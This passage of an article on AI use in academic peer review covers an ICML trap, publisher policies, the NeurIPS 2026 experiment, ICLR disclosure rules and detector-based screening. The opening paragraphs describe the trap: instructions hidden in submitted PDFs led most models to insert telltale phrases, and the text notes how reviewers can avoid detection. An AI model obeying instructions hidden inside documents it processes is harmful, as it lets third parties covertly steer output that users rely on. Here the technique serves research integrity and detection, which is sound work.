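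These penalties were for breaking an explicit promise, and Agarwal and colleagues made no claim about the quality of the reviews. Basing the penalties on a broken promise makes the rule clear, but they also fell on co-authors who may have done nothing wrong.

The trap caught between 4% and 5% of the reviewers under the ban, but in a later survey that excluded those caught, 22.5% admitted to using AI. The trap worked only if a reviewer uploaded the PDF, the model followed the instructions in it, and the reviewer failed to notice two odd phrases before pasting in the text. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. Now that the method is public, a reviewer can avoid being caught by reading the output carefully, and some survey respondents called the method obsolete.

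### What publishers and platforms allow

Journals are also relaxing their bans. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* described a policy that did not allow AI in peer review, yet more than a third of the reviewers who answered the publisher's survey admitted using it to write or improve their reports. IOP Publishing's *Generative AI (including ChatGPT)* now distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable uses. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* told reviewers not to upload manuscripts to any generative AI tool. The August 2026 version of *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) rules out only public or unsecured tools.

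Elsevier remains stricter about manuscripts, as Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*. PREreview, a website where anyone can publish a review of a preprint, has taken a different approach, which Sansing (2026) describes in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*.

| | Manuscript text in an AI tool | Permitted help | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Never, even in a private tool | Wording and structure of the reviewer's own report; general literature searches | Required, except for basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks |
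| Springer Nature | Not in public or unsecured tools | Support for the reviewer's own evaluation | Required |
| PREreview | Never a whole preprint | Ideas and structure, if declared | Required for ideas, structure or wholesale polishing, but not for a few sentences |

Elsevier's rule lets reviewers use AI to improve their reports, but only if they don't give it any of the manuscript's text, data, figures or findings. This is hard to follow exactly because useful criticism usually refers to the findings. A reviewer who wants help with the sentence "the drug's effect disappears in the older patients" would have to remove the result first, and many presumably won't bother. Springer Nature's rule avoids this problem, but reviewers must work out for themselves which tools are secure.

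PREreview objects that companies may train models on authors' work without their consent, and it holds that readers should know whether a person wrote a review. Confidentiality is not a concern because preprints are already public. Declared AI reviews are labelled "AI-supported review" and do not count towards the reviewer's record on ORCID, a registry that researchers use to list their work. This is fair to readers, but it gives anyone who reviews for credit a reason not to declare AI use.

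Authors have a similar reason not to disclose AI use. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies. All ten clearly required authors to disclose AI use, but only Wiley said directly that disclosed use in preparing a manuscript was not grounds for rejection. None offered an appeal specifically for disputes about AI. Disclosure is unlikely to become common while people expect it to count against them.

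### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

Because rules about outside tools are hard to enforce, a conference could provide its own tool and record how reviewers use it. NeurIPS set up an experiment with this approach for 2026, using a custom LLM built into its reviewing site. For each paper, it randomly assigned participating reviewers to work without AI, to use the model more or less freely, or to use it with structured guidance. Area chairs were to rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

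Researchers should be able to see from the logs what reviewers asked and how much of the answer ended up in the review, which they could not see in the ICML experiment. They could then separate, for example, the effect of checking a proof from that of asking for a list of weaknesses. But reviewers who agree to have their conversations recorded may be unusually careful. Reviewers in the group without AI could also use a chatbot elsewhere, although NeurIPS forbids sharing submissions with LLMs it has not approved.

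### What each arrangement needs

A complete ban needs enough reviewers who will accept it and a way to prove violations. ICML had enough reviewers, since two thirds were willing to work under a ban, but proving violations is harder. Detectors suit a ban better than a partial limit, because any sign of AI counts as a violation and detectors rarely flag fully human text. Even so, in tests by Saha and colleagues, Pangram classed 74.7% of AI-polished reviews as human. Where assessors give only a grade, as the REF does for individual articles, there is no published text to test. A ban therefore depends mostly on people keeping their word, and it fails if honest reviewers come to feel that they are doing extra work while others cheat.

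Allowing some AI help is less demanding for reviewers than a ban, but the rule must clearly separate help with wording from help with judgement. Reviewers at ICML did not find that distinction clear. Of those permitted to use AI, 40.7% used it to check technical correctness, which the policy neither allowed nor forbade. Detectors cannot reliably enforce the distinction because they mainly examine how a review is written.

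ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* therefore requires reviewers for the 2027 conference who use an LLM to submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Chairs can then check whether the final review goes beyond the reviewer's original assessment, and a large mismatch can lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own papers. A dishonest reviewer could still have a model write the original assessment too, or not disclose using one. But the rule protects honest reviewers from false accusations, which no detector can do, and the extra work may discourage casual use.

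An official, labelled AI review, as in the AAAI-26 pilot, does not need policing, because everyone knows where it came from. In the ICML survey, 53.9% of respondents supported trying one, though more of them wanted authors to opt in than wanted one for every paper. An official review does not remove the reason for secret AI use, because reviewers who are short of time still have to write their own reviews, and they could copy from the official one if it is available early. EMNLP, a language technology conference, is comparing several AI reviewing systems in 2026 but shows the AI reviews only to authors, after the authors have replied to the human reviewers. This keeps the AI from influencing the human reviews, but it also means the AI reviews cannot help the people who decide on the papers.

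Emi suggests that the official AI review could also help area chairs identify human reviews that add little because they only repeat the AI's points. A chair could discount such a review, whoever wrote it, without accusing anyone. But two reviewers may independently notice the same serious flaw as the AI, so the chair would have to discount the repetition without dismissing the flaw.

The remaining option is to let AI sift submissions and have people check its decisions or hear appeals. ICLR did this in 2026 to catch invented references. Software compared every paper's references with databases and the web, but it wrongly flagged many real ones, such as foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated. Area chairs and then programme chairs checked the flags, and at least three people looked at a flagged paper before the conference could reject it. Authors could still appeal. This worked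 because whether a reference exists is a matter of fact, which an author can settle by producing the paper.

Appeals are much less useful when an AI detector's result is harder to disprove. The 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, screened submissions with the detector Pangram. NeurIPS found that 273 of the 969 papers had the maximum score, meaning that every part of the text showed signs of AI. According to Saha and colleagues, the track rejected 178 papers for substantial AI use, after also considering authors' declarations and patterns of submission. An author who really wrote such a paper may have drafts to show, but proving the detector wrong is harder than producing a missing reference.

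If AI rejected papers or grant applications for low quality, authors would have even less to cite in an appeal, which would amount to asking for the human review they had not received. Appealing takes little effort, so most of them probably would. The institution would then either have people read nearly everything or reject appeals almost as quickly as the AI had rejected the submissions.
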